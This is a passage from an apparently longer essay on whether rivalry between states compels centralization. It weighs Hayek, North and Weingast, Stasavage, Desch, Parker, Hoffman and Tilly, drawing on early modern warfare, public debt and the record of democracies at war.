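One way to avoid the circle would be to define civilizations as the societies that withstood their rivals. Maas grants that farming states tended to outcompete neighboring herders. But he points out that at the end of the Bronze Age established states fell to the Sea Peoples, who lacked their technology, and that elaborate supply chains left some states more exposed to ecological shocks. Other societies without a central bureaucracy prospered beside empires or outlasted them. Treating the survivors we know about as the fittest is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible.

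The surviving evidence is also biased toward societies that built in stone. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were 400 to 700 feet high, taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning eventually burned them down. Suppose fifty ancient societies adopted some technology and fifty declined it, and twenty in each group lasted for centuries, so adopting it made no difference. If the adopters built in stone and the decliners in wood, archaeologists might identify 90 percent of the adopters but only 30 percent of the decliners. A historian would then count eighteen long-lived adopters and six long-lived decliners, and wrongly conclude that adopting the technology tripled a society's chances of lasting.

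Gaps in the record can also hide evidence for determinism, however. A people who refused a weapon and were wiped out within a generation may have left even fewer traces than a people who refused it and flourished, and nobody has counted these cases of selection. Maas's divergent paths are also weaker evidence against determinism than they seem if the society had no armed rival within reach. Islanders can keep using their stick charts if nobody with a compass threatens them, as Dafoe would expect, since his first condition is long and intense competition.

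Some determinists reply that technology converges even without rivalry. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who combined several catalogs of simultaneous invention into a list of 1,546 cases. The list shows that different people often hit on the same idea independently. It can't show how many ideas occurred to only one person, because the catalogs were compiled to record ideas that occurred to several. The list also concerns invention, while the dispute over compulsion is about what a society does once its neighbor has the invention.

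A fair test would start with a list of societies that had a dangerous rival with the technology, including societies known only from excavations or from their enemies' writings. Historians would rate the danger each society faced before checking whether it adopted the technology, then count how many refused it and were still independent a century later. A few such cases would not refute Dafoe, who allows for other pressures, but his defenders would have to say before the count how many would refute him.

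## The case that competition favors democracies and dispersed power

Some economists and political scientists think that states that keep power in many hands tend to beat their rivals, because concentrated power wastes knowledge, frightens lenders and leads rulers into wars they lose. If they are right, competition pushes states away from centralization, and Birch's assembly would weaken the country by surrendering its powers to a prince. But these scholars wrote about different kinds of dispersed power. Friedrich Hayek wrote about spreading economic decisions among many people, Douglass North and Barry Weingast about requiring a king to get parliament's consent, and others about elected governments. A state can have any one of these without the others.

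### Knowledge that no ministry can collect

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central planner cannot obtain the knowledge that good planning requires. Much of it concerns particular places and moments. A shipper who fills half-empty tramp steamers for a living knows which ship has room this week and who has cargo waiting. A ministry can ask for statistics, but compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be important to the decision. Hayek concluded that the decision should be left to the "man on the spot."

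That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he can learn most of it from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, most of them without needing to know why it became scarce.

Hayek was writing about efficiency, but his argument extends to rivalry between states if efficiency makes a state stronger. If Alder's ministry allocates every ton of iron while Birch lets its foundries buy what they need, Birch should waste less and get more guns from the same ore. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because of change, so the gap should be widest when conditions change quickly, as they do in war. Yet in both world wars parliamentary governments took over much of the allocation of steel, shipping and labor, so their leaders evidently thought common priorities were worth some waste.

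Hayek allowed that well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. His argument is therefore weaker for a single large weapons project than for a whole economy. It also supports markets more than elections, because an autocrat can let markets set prices. Dispersing decisions is an advantage only while local knowledge is hard to gather centrally, and AI might make it easier.

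### Why lenders trusted a king who could not cheat them

Borrowing lets a government spend several years' taxes on one war. Suppose a lender can earn 4 percent safely elsewhere and believes that a ruler will refuse to repay a one-year loan with probability *p*. The lender breaks even at the interest rate *r* for which (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) = 1.04. The ruler therefore has to offer about 5 percent if *p* is 1 percent, and nearly 16 percent if *p* is 10 percent.

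A ruler who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, point out that this reason weakens in a major war. A king who may lose his throne next year cares little about what lenders will charge him in ten years. Lenders therefore have the least reason to trust his promise when he most needs the money, and he would be better off if he were unable to break it.

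England's Stuart kings could break the terms of their loans. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year ended he paid the interest, kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The lenders then received no interest for several years and did not get their principal back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

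After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament helped replace James II with William III, the crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent. Parliament began setting aside a particular tax to cover the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to a large loan to incorporate as the Bank of England. The Bank handled the government's loan accounts and needed Parliament's consent to lend to the crown. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payment too, making it hard for the government to use its current loan.

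Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, roughly 40 percent of national output. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade and 3 percent in the 1730s. A tax that yields £1 million a year can pay the interest on about £7 million at 14 percent, but on about £33 million at 3 percent. North and Weingast think this ability to borrow played a critical part in defeating France.

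Schultz and Weingast generalized the argument in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003). They held that institutions associated with democracy give a state more money to spend in long rivalries, because its lenders can punish leaders who default. Supporters point to four such rivalries that the liberal side won: the Dutch against Spain, Britain against France from 1689 to 1815, the Western allies against Germany, and the United States against the Soviet Union. But four cases are few, and they involve the same few countries. The Soviet Union also fought on the liberal side against Hitler. Much earlier, democratic Athens lost the Peloponnesian War to authoritarian Sparta after more than two decades of fighting.

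### Parliaments and creditors

Economic historians disagree about how much changed in 1688. *Constitutions and commitment* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2002) shows that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century, rose and fell with political instability, and moved together with Dutch rates. The Dutch had no constitutional revolution in 1688, so the parallel suggests that something common to both capital markets affected rates. Sussman and Yafeh also find that the extra return investors demanded for holding British debt increased in the decades after the Revolution. They describe the volume of debt as low for nearly a century, which is hard to reconcile with North and Weingast's estimate that by 1720 it was about as large as a year's national output. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) defends the importance of 1688 but credits a different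 set of reforms.

In *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, David Stasavage (2015) accepts that institutions mattered and asks who controlled them. He uses interest rates from 31 European states and cities between 1250 and 1750. City-states typically borrowed at about two percentage points less than kingdoms. Their councils met often and managed spending and debt directly, whereas a kingdom's assembly met rarely and at most approved taxes. But councils lowered interest rates only when merchants controlled them. In cities where merchants held more than half the seats, the rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower, after Stasavage allowed for lasting differences between cities and for changes that affected all of them. Merchants bought most of the debt, while other townspeople paid most of the taxes that serviced it. When a revolt brought Simone Boccanegra to power in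 Genoa in 1339, the new government burned the official list of its creditors.

The Dutch Republic applied the same arrangement to a larger territory. Eighteen towns each had a representative in the Estates of Holland, while the nobility and the countryside shared one. Town councillors usually chose their own successors, and many of the men who controlled the budget had invested heavily in the public debt. By the early seventeenth century the Republic was borrowing at about 3 percent. French creditors had much less influence. In 1576 the king asked France's national representative assembly for taxes to pay annuities held mostly by Parisians. The provincial majority refused, which helped bring about a default.

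Stasavage finds a similar pattern in eleven countries between 1789 and 1913. Making ministers answerable to parliament was associated with lower interest rates on government borrowing only where fewer than half of adult men could vote. For a country paying 6 percent, the long-run effect was a fall to about 5 percent. Countries where ministers were answerable and most men could vote paid higher rates than countries with neither reform. So the states that could borrow more cheaply were those whose creditors could restrain the ruler and did not have to worry much about other taxpayers. Power in these states was more dispersed than under an absolute king, but few people would call them democracies.

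Modern evidence is mixed too. *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type* (Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh, 2012) describes a study of eighty developing countries in which democracies paid about the same interest as autocracies and rescheduled their debts more often. Another study, of fifty developing countries, found no difference in credit ratings between democracies and otherwise similar autocracies.

Beaulieu and colleagues answer that these comparisons leave out the governments that could not borrow on acceptable terms. Between 1987 and 2003 the two main rating agencies rated democracies in 67 percent of the years observed and autocracies in only 17 percent. The rated autocracies were unusual, including oil-rich monarchies, China and Singapore, so they are a poor guide to how autocracies in general compare with democracies. But some autocracies may have stayed out of the market because they had no need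 to borrow, so the gap in ratings probably overstates how much autocracy limits access to credit. China's rating also shows that a large autocracy can get credit.

### A strong state under a parliament

Britain's experience suggests that a state need not give up shared rule to become strong. In 1617 James I could spend the crown's revenue largely as he pleased, but it came to only £450,000, and he spent £36,000 more than that. His family kept selling crown lands to cover such gaps, which reduced the crown's later income. William III needed Parliament to authorize the purposes of his spending, but he had far more money for war than James. By 1697 his government was spending £7.9 million a year, more than four times what it had spent in 1688.

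Parliament's control helped the crown raise money. People have a reason to hide their property from a king who can seize it at will, and they pay and lend more readily when they can check how the money is spent. Under the settlement of 1688, Parliament agreed to supply enough revenue for the government's needs, which also removed much of the crown's motive to confiscate property.

North and Weingast explain why Parliament didn't then behave as badly as the king had. Only the crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it, so anyone who wanted a favor from the state had to win over both. Judges no longer depended on the crown and could enforce agreements against the government. The Whigs, the party with the closest ties to commerce, also wanted the state to leave the courts and markets alone.

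Lenders might therefore give Birch better terms if its assembly kept its power over the budget. The sociologist Charles Tilly describes several paths by which European states found the means to make war, and Britain and Castile took different ones. Castile's assembly, the Cortes, could veto taxes, but the country was too large for it to meet often, and it never gained control of spending. The crown still ran up debts of about ten times its annual revenue by the middle of the sixteenth century. In 1598 it was paying over 6 percent on its long-term debt, compared with 3 percent in Genoa. A king without close oversight thus paid about twice as much for credit, which was a serious handicap in a long war but did not prevent him from competing.

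### Choosing wars and winning them

In 1992 the political scientist David Lake explained why democracies might win wars as well as finance them. An autocrat can take much more from his subjects than it costs to protect them, so he profits from conquering more subjects. Voters prevent elected leaders from profiting this way. Lake expected democracies to start fewer wars of expansion, devote more resources to security, enjoy more public support and form large coalitions against aggressors.

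Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, report that democracies win about 80 percent of their wars. They argue that elected leaders start only wars they expect to win, because voters may punish a defeat, and that soldiers from democratic societies show more initiative and have better leaders. They reject the explanation that democracies win simply because they have more money or more allies.

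Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, repeated both counts with updated data. By Lake's method, he found 31 wars since 1815 that involved a democracy. Three were draws, and democracies won 23 of the other 28, or 82 percent. By Reiter and Stam's method, which compares the more democratic side with the less democratic one, the more democratic side won 36 of 51 wars, or 71 percent. Desch also cites a finding that the stronger side won nearly 71 percent of the wars between states from 1800 to 1998. Being more democratic thus predicts victory about as well as being stronger does, though the more democratic side may often have been the stronger one too.

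Desch thinks past wars were often poor tests of whether democracy helps a state win. He excluded wars in which an autocratic ally supplied most of the winning side's strength, wars in which one side had more than twice the other's resources on at least two of three measures, and wars that mattered much more to one side. He also split up conflicts that the data had combined. That left 21 fair fights out of 75 wars, and the more democratic side won 12 of them. Tossing a coin 21 times would produce at least 12 heads about a third of the time.

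Desch concludes that regime type "hardly matters," but his figures do not show this. If democracies won 70 percent of fair fights, a sample of 21 would still contain 12 wins or fewer about one time in seven. His statistical model has the same weakness. In the version with 197 observations and no other variables, a country at the bottom of a 21-point democracy scale has about a 41 percent chance of winning, and a country at the top about 69 percent. When he corrects the coding and keeps only the 34 observations from fair fights, the estimated effect of each point on the scale hardly changes (0.0364 instead of 0.0359), but it loses statistical significance because the smaller sample more than doubles the uncertainty.

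Desch's exclusion of wars in which one side was far stronger is also questionable when the subject is competition between political systems. If dispersed power makes a country richer, improves its credit and attracts allies, then it wins partly because it enters wars with twice its enemy's resources. Desch would count such a war only if his opponents could prove that the political system had caused the imbalance. That demand is fair, but even if they cannot meet it, the system may still have contributed to the imbalance.

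Desch is more persuasive about where the democratic victories come from. Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56 percent of the cases involving the most democratic states in Reiter and Stam's data, and for 75 percent of those states' wins. Britain has won 35 of its roughly 43 wars since 1648, many of them long before most British men could vote, while France has won 18 of 31. Desch suggests that Britain's wealth, its allies and the sea around it made it both democratic and hard to beat. The credit argument fits Britain's record equally well, because Parliament controlled the money for most of that period.

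Very autocratic states also win often, and those in between do worst. Desch suspects that success depends on whether a regime is firmly established. If so, Birch would do worst during a half-finished change of government, whether it was moving toward democracy or away from it.

Later studies have weakened both of Reiter and Stam's explanations. Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long (2004), in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, traced much of the apparent battlefield advantage to a skilled population, good relations between officers and politicians, and culture. An autocracy could have at least the first two. Alexander Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, put the draws back into the data, separated states that joined a war later from those in it from the start, and found that democracies had no significant advantage. He also examined Vietnam, where domestic politics helped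 push Lyndon Johnson to escalate a war he doubted he could win.

### Growth, size and the world wars

Democracy could also help a state over a longer period by making its economy grow. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump and would have recovered somewhat anyway, so the economists compared countries with similar recent growth instead of simply comparing each country before and after its transition. They estimated that becoming a democracy raises output per person by about 20 percent in the long run, or roughly an extra 0.7 percent a year if spread over 25 years.

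If strength in war were proportional to output, a country with 20 percent more output than its rival would have a 55 percent chance of winning an indecisive contest (*m* = 1 in the formula given earlier) and an 86 percent chance of winning a decisive one (*m* = 10). But a country can also gain such a lead by having more people. An autocracy with 20 percent less output per person and twice the population has 60 percent more total output.

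*The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers* (Gat 2007) argues that the size of countries was central to the outcome of the twentieth century. In Gat's account, capitalist autocracies such as Germany and Japan lost the world wars because they were medium-sized countries facing a coalition that included the continent-sized United States, not because they were less efficient than democracies. If the United States had not existed or had stayed out of the wars, the autocracies might have won, and historians might now be explaining why their victory was inevitable.

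Desch's figures for the Second World War support much of this. The coalition against Japan produced thirteen times as much iron and steel as Japan and had ten times its population. The coalition against Germany had almost four times Germany's iron and steel, and the Soviet Union did most of the fighting, facing some 85 percent of the German army for most of the war. In the spring of 1940, Germany had slightly fewer resources than France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands combined, but it beat them in weeks.

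Gat's argument is weaker if America's institutions contributed to its size and wealth. The promise of land, votes and secure property drew millions of immigrants, and Lake would add that democracies find allies more easily. But institutions did not create the continent's farmland and ore or the ocean separating it from Europe. A 20 percent growth advantage would also have done little for a democracy the size of Belgium.

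### When armies needed everyone

War may have favored broad participation only while armies needed millions of men, which is another reason to doubt that it always will. A ruler who needs much of the population to fight has reason to offer something in return, such as votes, schools or pensions. He has less reason to if a few thousand specialists can win the war.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, 2014) covers military size in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage trace the mass army to the railroad, which made it possible to move and feed far more soldiers, and find little evidence that the French Revolution had already transformed the scale of mobilization. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike accurately from a distance made very large armies less useful, and the great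 powers reduced theirs.

If this is right, the bargaining power that ordinary people gained from military service depended on a technology that lasted little more than a century. Mass mobilization gave subjects something to bargain with, but it did not force rulers to share power. Autocracies could use railroads too, and Germany and Russia raised enormous armies without giving their parliaments control of the government. Smaller armies take away that bargaining power, but governments must still pay for expensive weapons, and lenders still have reason to prefer a government that cannot repudiate its debts.

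## Whether gunpowder warfare forced rulers to centralize

The mass armies of the railroad age may have given ordinary people bargaining power, but many historians have argued that the gunpowder armies of earlier centuries strengthened kings. In their account, cannon and muskets required new fortifications and drilled infantry, which in turn required larger armies that stayed together in peacetime. These cost more than a king's ordinary income, so he needed new taxes and officials to collect them. With the officials and the soldiers, he could overrule his nobles and towns. Charles Tilly and others made this part of the *bellicist theory*, which holds that preparing for and fighting wars built the centralized state. Alder and Birch took every step at once, but European rulers took about three centuries, and some stopped partway.

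### From muskets to standing armies

Michael Roberts, a historian of Sweden, gave this argument its best-known form in a 1955 lecture, *The Military Revolution, 1560-1660* (1956). He started with tactics. In the 1590s Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch Republic's army, began replacing deep squares of pikemen with thinner lines that included more musketeers, and King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden later took this further. Muskets were slow to load, so the front rank fired together, then marched to the back to reload while the next rank fired. Soldiers needed long practice to do this under attack, and a government that sent them home each autumn lost the money it had spent training them. Roberts argued that rulers therefore kept them on through the winter, that steadier troops let commanders attempt campaigns with several armies at once, and that these campaigns needed far more men, in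 some states ten times as many.

Geoffrey Parker accepted that armies grew, but his *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660* (1976) showed that Roberts's explanation had the dates wrong. The emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, before Maurice was born, and the Spanish army in the Netherlands had 86,000 in 1574, when Maurice was six. Several Italian states had kept standing armies in the fifteenth century. The old tactics could also still win after the new ones appeared, since Spanish infantry, of the kind Roberts considered outdated, routed the Swedes at Nördlingen in 1634.

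Drill did spread much as we would expect from emulation. Maurice and Gustavus both overhauled their armies after their predecessors suffered disastrous defeats, and both borrowed from Spain's generals and from ancient writers. Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, traces the rotating volley in Europe to a letter that Maurice's cousin sent him in December 1594. Gustavus won with volleys at Breitenfeld in September 1631. Fourteen months later, at Lützen, his Catholic enemies fired volleys back. They had copied the technique without needing a new form of government.

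Even the standing army was partly a way to save money. In Roberts's account, rulers made mercenary forces permanent mainly to reduce their burden on the state. A ruler who expected a long peace could instead decide that it was cheaper to disband them.

### Walls, sieges and numbers

Parker's explanation rests on fortification rather than drill. By the middle of the fifteenth century, good siege guns could quickly bring down the high, thin walls of a medieval castle. Ferdinand and Isabella brought almost 180 siege guns against Granada in the 1480s, and strongholds that had held out for centuries fell easily. Italian architects responded with low, thick walls and projecting bastions, which let defenders fire along the face of the wall at anyone who reached it. By the 1520s the design was mature, and attackers usually had to surround a town fortified this way and starve it.

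Starving a town took many men, because the besiegers had to form a ring around it beyond the range of its guns and also defend themselves against any relief army. At 's-Hertogenbosch in 1629, the ring was 40 kilometers long and the besieging army had 25,000 men, according to the lecture notes *Was there a Military Revolution*. That is one man for every 1.6 meters, including the cooks and the sick. Doubling the radius of the ring would double its length, so besiegers needed larger armies when a town's guns had a longer range.

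The locations of bastions are good evidence that rulers were compelled to build them. Rulers built them in exposed places such as Lombardy, Hungary, the Low Countries and the south coast of England. In central France, Germany and most of the British Isles, bastions were scarce and armies went on fighting battles. If prestige had been the main motive, the new walls would probably have appeared in safe places too.

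It is harder to show that the walls forced every ruler to have a larger army. Rulers needed one to capture fortified towns, but those who only wanted to keep their own could get by with garrisons. Bastions also helped people resist centralization. The towns of Holland and Zealand rebelled against the king of Spain in 1572 and held out behind their walls against one of the largest armies in Europe. The republic they founded left most power with the towns.

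Parker's estimates of army sizes, in thousands of men, don't show a steady climb:

| | 1470s | 1550s | 1590s | 1630s | 1670s | 1700s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 20 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 70 | 50 |
| France | 40 | 50 | 80 | 150 | 120 | 400 |
| Dutch Republic | – | – | 20 | 50 | 110 | 100 |
| Sweden | – | – | 15 | 45 | 63 | 100 |

Parker writes of a tenfold increase in the size of armies between 1530 and 1710. In his table, France's army grew tenfold only if we start in the 1470s, and most of the increase came after the 1670s. Spain's army grew fifteenfold and then lost three quarters of its men by the 1670s (the last Spanish figure covers only Spain itself). *Approximate Size of European Armies, 1475-1705*, a later version of the table, gives England 70,000 men in 1655 and 15,000 in 1675. England had paid off most of Oliver Cromwell's army when the monarchy returned, and it could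 manage with a smaller army because the sea protected it.

The figures are doubtful because officers listed nonexistent soldiers to pocket their pay, so payrolls can greatly overstate an army's strength. David Parrott, a historian of the French army, found no significant growth in French forces during the period when bastioned fortresses spread. If he is right, Parker's mechanism fails in one of the states where it should have worked best.

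Clifford Rogers thinks there was a series of military revolutions rather than one, beginning with infantry in the fourteenth century, artillery in the fifteenth and fortification in the sixteenth. Each was a short burst of change followed by a longer period of slow adjustment, a pattern he took from the biological theory of punctuated equilibrium. Parker has since adopted the idea. This sequence also weakens the claim that gunpowder warfare pushed politics in one direction. Flemish townsmen and Swiss villagers, fighting on foot with pikes, beat noble cavalry. Siege guns then favored kings, who could afford more of them than a rebellious duke could, but within a century bastions gave some of the advantage back to defenders.

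### Officials, contractors and money

An army of 50,000 needed 50,000 loaves a day, at a time when only ten cities in Europe had more than 60,000 people. Parker finds that armies grew in the 1530s but not again until the 1580s, because no government could assemble, pay and feed a larger force. Administrative reforms came in waves in the 1530s, the 1580s and the late seventeenth century, the same periods in which armies grew. This pattern fits the bellicist theory that war strengthened states, but it would also fit if rulers became stronger for other reasons and then used their new power to raise larger armies.

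Jeremy Black argues for that second order of events. His *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?* places Roberts's thesis within the longer history of portable firearms. Black sees limited change between 1560 and 1660 compared with the periods before and after. He argues that armies grew most after 1660, when crowns and nobles had stopped fighting each other and could work together. The French figures fit, since the great increase came under Louis XIV, after the civil wars of the 1640s and 1650s. Competition could still explain both the administrative reform and the larger armies, because a king who expects a war may reform his treasury before he raises more soldiers.

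Parrott's work is a more serious problem for the chain, because it shows that a ruler could raise a large army with few officials. He could commission a colonel, who borrowed money to recruit and arm a regiment as an investment. The colonel recovered his outlay from the ruler's payments, from plunder and from "contributions", regular sums that towns in the army's path paid to avoid being sacked. Between 1631 and 1634, about 300 of these contractors were raising troops in Germany alone. The smallest were minor gentry with a single company. The largest, Albrecht von Wallenstein, raised whole armies for the Habsburg emperor and commanded the Catholic side at Lützen.

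Gustavus Adolphus, Roberts's model king, relied on the same market for hired troops. When he died, he had 20,000 men at Lützen and 100,000 elsewhere, although Parker's table gives Sweden an army of 45,000 in that decade. Most of the additional men were in regiments hired in Germany, which lived largely off German territory. Sweden had about a million people and could not have raised that many soldiers itself or paid for them from its own taxes, however many officials it employed.

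Parrott thinks that contracting worked well and was not just a stopgap for governments too weak to do better. Rulers still had reason to fear it. In 1634 the emperor had Wallenstein killed on suspicion of treason. Parker notes that, outside the Ottoman Empire, only Cromwell used his army to take power from his civilian employers, but also that governments watched their commanders closely. War departments later pushed most of the contractors out. If competition had forced this, we should find state-run armies repeatedly beating contracted ones. The Thirty Years' War can't show that, because contractors raised troops for both sides.

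The evidence that armies forced rulers to raise more money is much stronger. In 1596 the Spanish secretary of war estimated that the same number of soldiers cost three times as much as under the previous king. Rulers who couldn't pay their soldiers faced mutinies, as Spain did for decades and Sweden in 1633 and 1635. But governments found the money in different ways. Spain borrowed against up to ten years of future revenue. The Dutch raised their war spending from 13 million florins a year in the 1620s to 19 million in the 1640s without a mutiny, although their central government was weak and the towns controlled the budget.

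### Hoffman's tournament

In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2012) asks why Europeans came to dominate gunpowder technology, which the Chinese had invented and armies across Eurasia used expertly. He thinks historians' usual explanation, competition between Europe's states, is not enough on its own, because other regions had plenty of wars too. He models war as a tournament in which two rulers spend resources to win a prize that only one can have.

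Rulers *i* and *j* compete for a prize worth *P*, which may be territory, trade or glory. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to take part, for things like a navy or a tax office. Each then spends an amount of resources *z* at a cost of *c* per unit, where *c* is high if subjects resist taxation. A ruler's chance of winning is his share of total spending, which is the formula for an indecisive contest given earlier (*m* = 1). Ruler *i* therefore expects

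*P·zᵢ / (zᵢ + zⱼ) − cᵢzᵢ − b*.

He keeps adding resources until one more unit gains him only as much as it costs. If *Z* is total spending, one more unit raises his chance of winning by *zⱼ / Z²*, so he stops where *P·zⱼ / Z² = cᵢ*. His rival stops where *P·zᵢ / Z² = cⱼ*. Adding the two equations gives *P / Z = cᵢ + cⱼ*, and so

*Z = P / (cᵢ + cⱼ)*.

The second equation then gives *i*'s chance of winning, *zᵢ / Z = cⱼ / (cᵢ + cⱼ)*. His expected prize is *P* times that chance, and his variable cost is *cᵢ* times his spending, or *P·cᵢcⱼ / (cᵢ + cⱼ)²*. Subtracting this and the fixed cost leaves a payoff of

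*P·cⱼ² / (cᵢ + cⱼ)² − b*.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 5 and both rulers have a unit cost of 1. Total spending is 50, and each ruler expects to gain 100 × ¼ − 5 = 20, so both fight. If *j*'s unit cost rises to 4, he would win only one time in five and expect 100 × 1/25 − 5 = −1, so he stays out. *i* then takes the prize unopposed, and neither spends much on guns. If both have a unit cost of 4, each again expects to gain 20 and they fight, but total spending is only 12.5. Rulers can therefore fight often while spending little.

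Hoffman argues that military spending matters because people improve weapons by using them. Each campaign gives gunners, founders and shipwrights more chances to find improvements, and afterward both sides can copy them and start the next war from there. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, a review of his 2015 book, describes four conditions for sustained improvement. Rulers must fight often, spend heavily, use gunpowder weapons rather than older ones, and face few obstacles to adopting innovations from elsewhere. Western Europe met all four for centuries. According to another review (Daudin 2016), Hoffman traces this to centuries of fighting after the fall of Rome, which left elites who prized glory and despised cowards, and to the Western Church, which worked against any ruler who might have united the continent.

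The model explains improvements in weapons better than it explains centralization. A ruler may have a low *c* because his parliament trusts him with money or because no parliament can stop him. Unlike Birch's reluctant assembly, Hoffman's rulers also fight largely because they want the prize, and their subjects bear much of the cost. The model can describe compulsion if the loser forfeits his throne. In the example, if this raised the value of winning from 100 to 200 for both rulers, the weak ruler would expect 200 × 1/25 − 5 = 3 more from fighting than from staying out, so he would fight despite his poor odds.

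### The gunpowder empires

Outside Europe, rulers used the same weapons within different political orders. The Ottoman sultans had a salaried standing infantry, the janissaries, in the late fourteenth century, before muskets were important. A chronicle entry for 1595 describes janissaries firing by ranks at almost the same time as the Dutch did. Parker cites this evidence, which Günhan Börekçi found, but insists that only the Dutch invention led to the battle of Lützen. He may be right about Europe, but the Ottoman case shows that a ruler could have a centralized army before he had the weapons that supposedly required one.

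The janissaries later became an obstacle to the sultans because they were united and close enough to the palace to block reforms that threatened their privileges. European rulers who had hired contractors faced no single corps with that much leverage. As war became more expensive, the sultans also sold private bidders the right to collect taxes and relied more on provincial notables to supply troops. Military costs thus helped disperse power in the Ottoman provinces, though they are said to have concentrated it in France.

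Babur founded the Mughal Empire in India after a victory at Panipat in 1526, where he used cannon and matchlock muskets. His successors ruled through ranked nobles, who had to supply set numbers of horsemen, usually in return for the right to collect revenue from assigned land. Muskets were common in the countryside, and the emperors never had a monopoly on force. After the empire broke up in the eighteenth century, its successor states often fought each other, but their rulers struggled to collect taxes. This resembles the example in which both rulers have a cost of 4. Hoffman gives a similar explanation for why Indian states bought or copied improved weapons more than they developed their own.

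China had a central bureaucracy many centuries before it had guns, so guns can't have produced it. Its most dangerous enemies were often nomads on horseback. Early firearms were often less useful against them than cavalry, because nomads had no towns to besiege and could ride away from slow infantry. China was also so much larger than most of its neighbors that few could hope to compete with it militarily. Even so, by the 1630s a Chinese military manual showed musketeers firing in ranks. Tonio Andrade, in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), argues that China kept up with Europe while it was fighting major wars and fell behind during the long peace of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. That fits Hoffman's emphasis on repeated use.

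To support the larger claim for gunpowder, Parker points out that Europeans held less than a tenth of the world's habitable land in 1500 and about a third by 1775. Jason Sharman replies in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that they seldom won this land with the large drilled armies of the military revolution. They usually sent small expeditions, often under private companies, and depended on local allies and, in the Americas, on epidemics. In Asia they mostly stayed on the coast and deferred to the great empires. Measuring conquest by land area favors Parker's case, because Siberia and the Americas make up much of the total. Sharman's argument is strongest for Asia before about 1750, when rulers there with large armies had little reason to think they had to organize like Europeans to survive.

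### Which steps rulers could refuse

Rulers with dangerous neighbors on open ground had little choice but to adopt cannon and bastions. Without them, they could lose a town in days, and they built bastions mainly where that danger existed. Drill also spread under pressure, although an army could still win without the latest drill, as the Spanish did at Nördlingen.

The size of an army depended more on what its ruler wanted than on gunpowder technology. Besieging fortified towns took tens of thousands of men, but many kings chose to besiege them for land or glory. Once one king had a large army, however, his neighbors needed larger garrisons, allies or armies of their own, even if they had no wish to expand. England could stay out of this competition for a time because it was on an island.

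Every ruler who kept a large army had to find the money for it, but there were many ways to do so. Contractors, merchant-controlled towns, tax farmers and royal officials all funded gunpowder armies, sometimes for generations. The Dutch funded theirs while spreading power more widely than the king they were fighting, which is hard to explain if gunpowder required centralized rule. By 1700 the larger European states had brought most of their soldiers under direct government control, so contracting may have had disadvantages that emerged over a longer period. But even then Louis XIV governed without a national assembly, while his English and Dutch enemies had to ask theirs for money every year.

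## Whether war made states, and what the data show

Charles Tilly tried to explain why European rulers paid for their wars in such different ways, and why their states still ended up alike. He wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war," and gave the full theory in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990).

### Tilly's cycle

The theory describes a cycle. A prince who fights his neighbors needs soldiers, food and money, and takes them from his subjects. The subjects hide their grain, riot or refuse to vote taxes. He can send troops against them, but bargaining is often cheaper, so he offers something in return, such as a say in taxation. He also needs people to assess property, collect the taxes, buy bread for the army and manage its debts. The debts and many of the officials remain after the war. The prince therefore starts the next war with a larger administration,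 which can take more from his subjects than before.

The prince doesn't have to want a strong state for this to happen. Tilly thought that national states were mostly a by-product of preparing for war, and he criticized earlier scholars for assuming that rulers had set out to build them. He also noticed that, paradoxically, the civilian-run offices that paid and fed the army became a counterweight to it over time.

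Rulers went through the cycle in different ways, depending on the resources available to them. In Russia and Prussia, where towns were few and cash was scarce, rulers used landlords and officials to squeeze taxes and recruits out of the peasants, a path Tilly called *coercion-intensive*. Venice and the Dutch Republic followed a *capital-intensive* path, borrowing from merchants and hiring soldiers, which required fewer officials. Rulers in France and England could draw on both strong landlords and rich towns, a path he called *capitalized coercion*. Once war required both large national armies and a lot of money, states like France and England had the advantage, and the others became more like them or disappeared.

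People often shorten Tilly's argument to "more war, more state." A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva objects that his 1990 book starts from a different question, that of why Europe had so many kinds of state for so long before they converged. Tilly also dated the greatest change late. By his account, despite three centuries of frequent war, nearly all rulers, including the French king, governed their provinces through nobles, towns and other intermediaries until the French Revolution.

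### Fewer states or larger ones

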